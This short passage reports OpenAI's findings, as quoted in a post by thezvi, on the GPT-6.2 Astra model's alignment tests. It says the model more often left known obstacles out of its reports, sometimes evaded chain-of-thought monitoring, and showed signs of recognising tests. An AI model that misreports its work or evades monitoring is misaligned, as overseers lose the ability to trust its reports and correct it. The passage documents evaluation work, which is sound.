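OpenAI planned to give the same base model more reinforcement learning, and later released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes its good results harder to trust.
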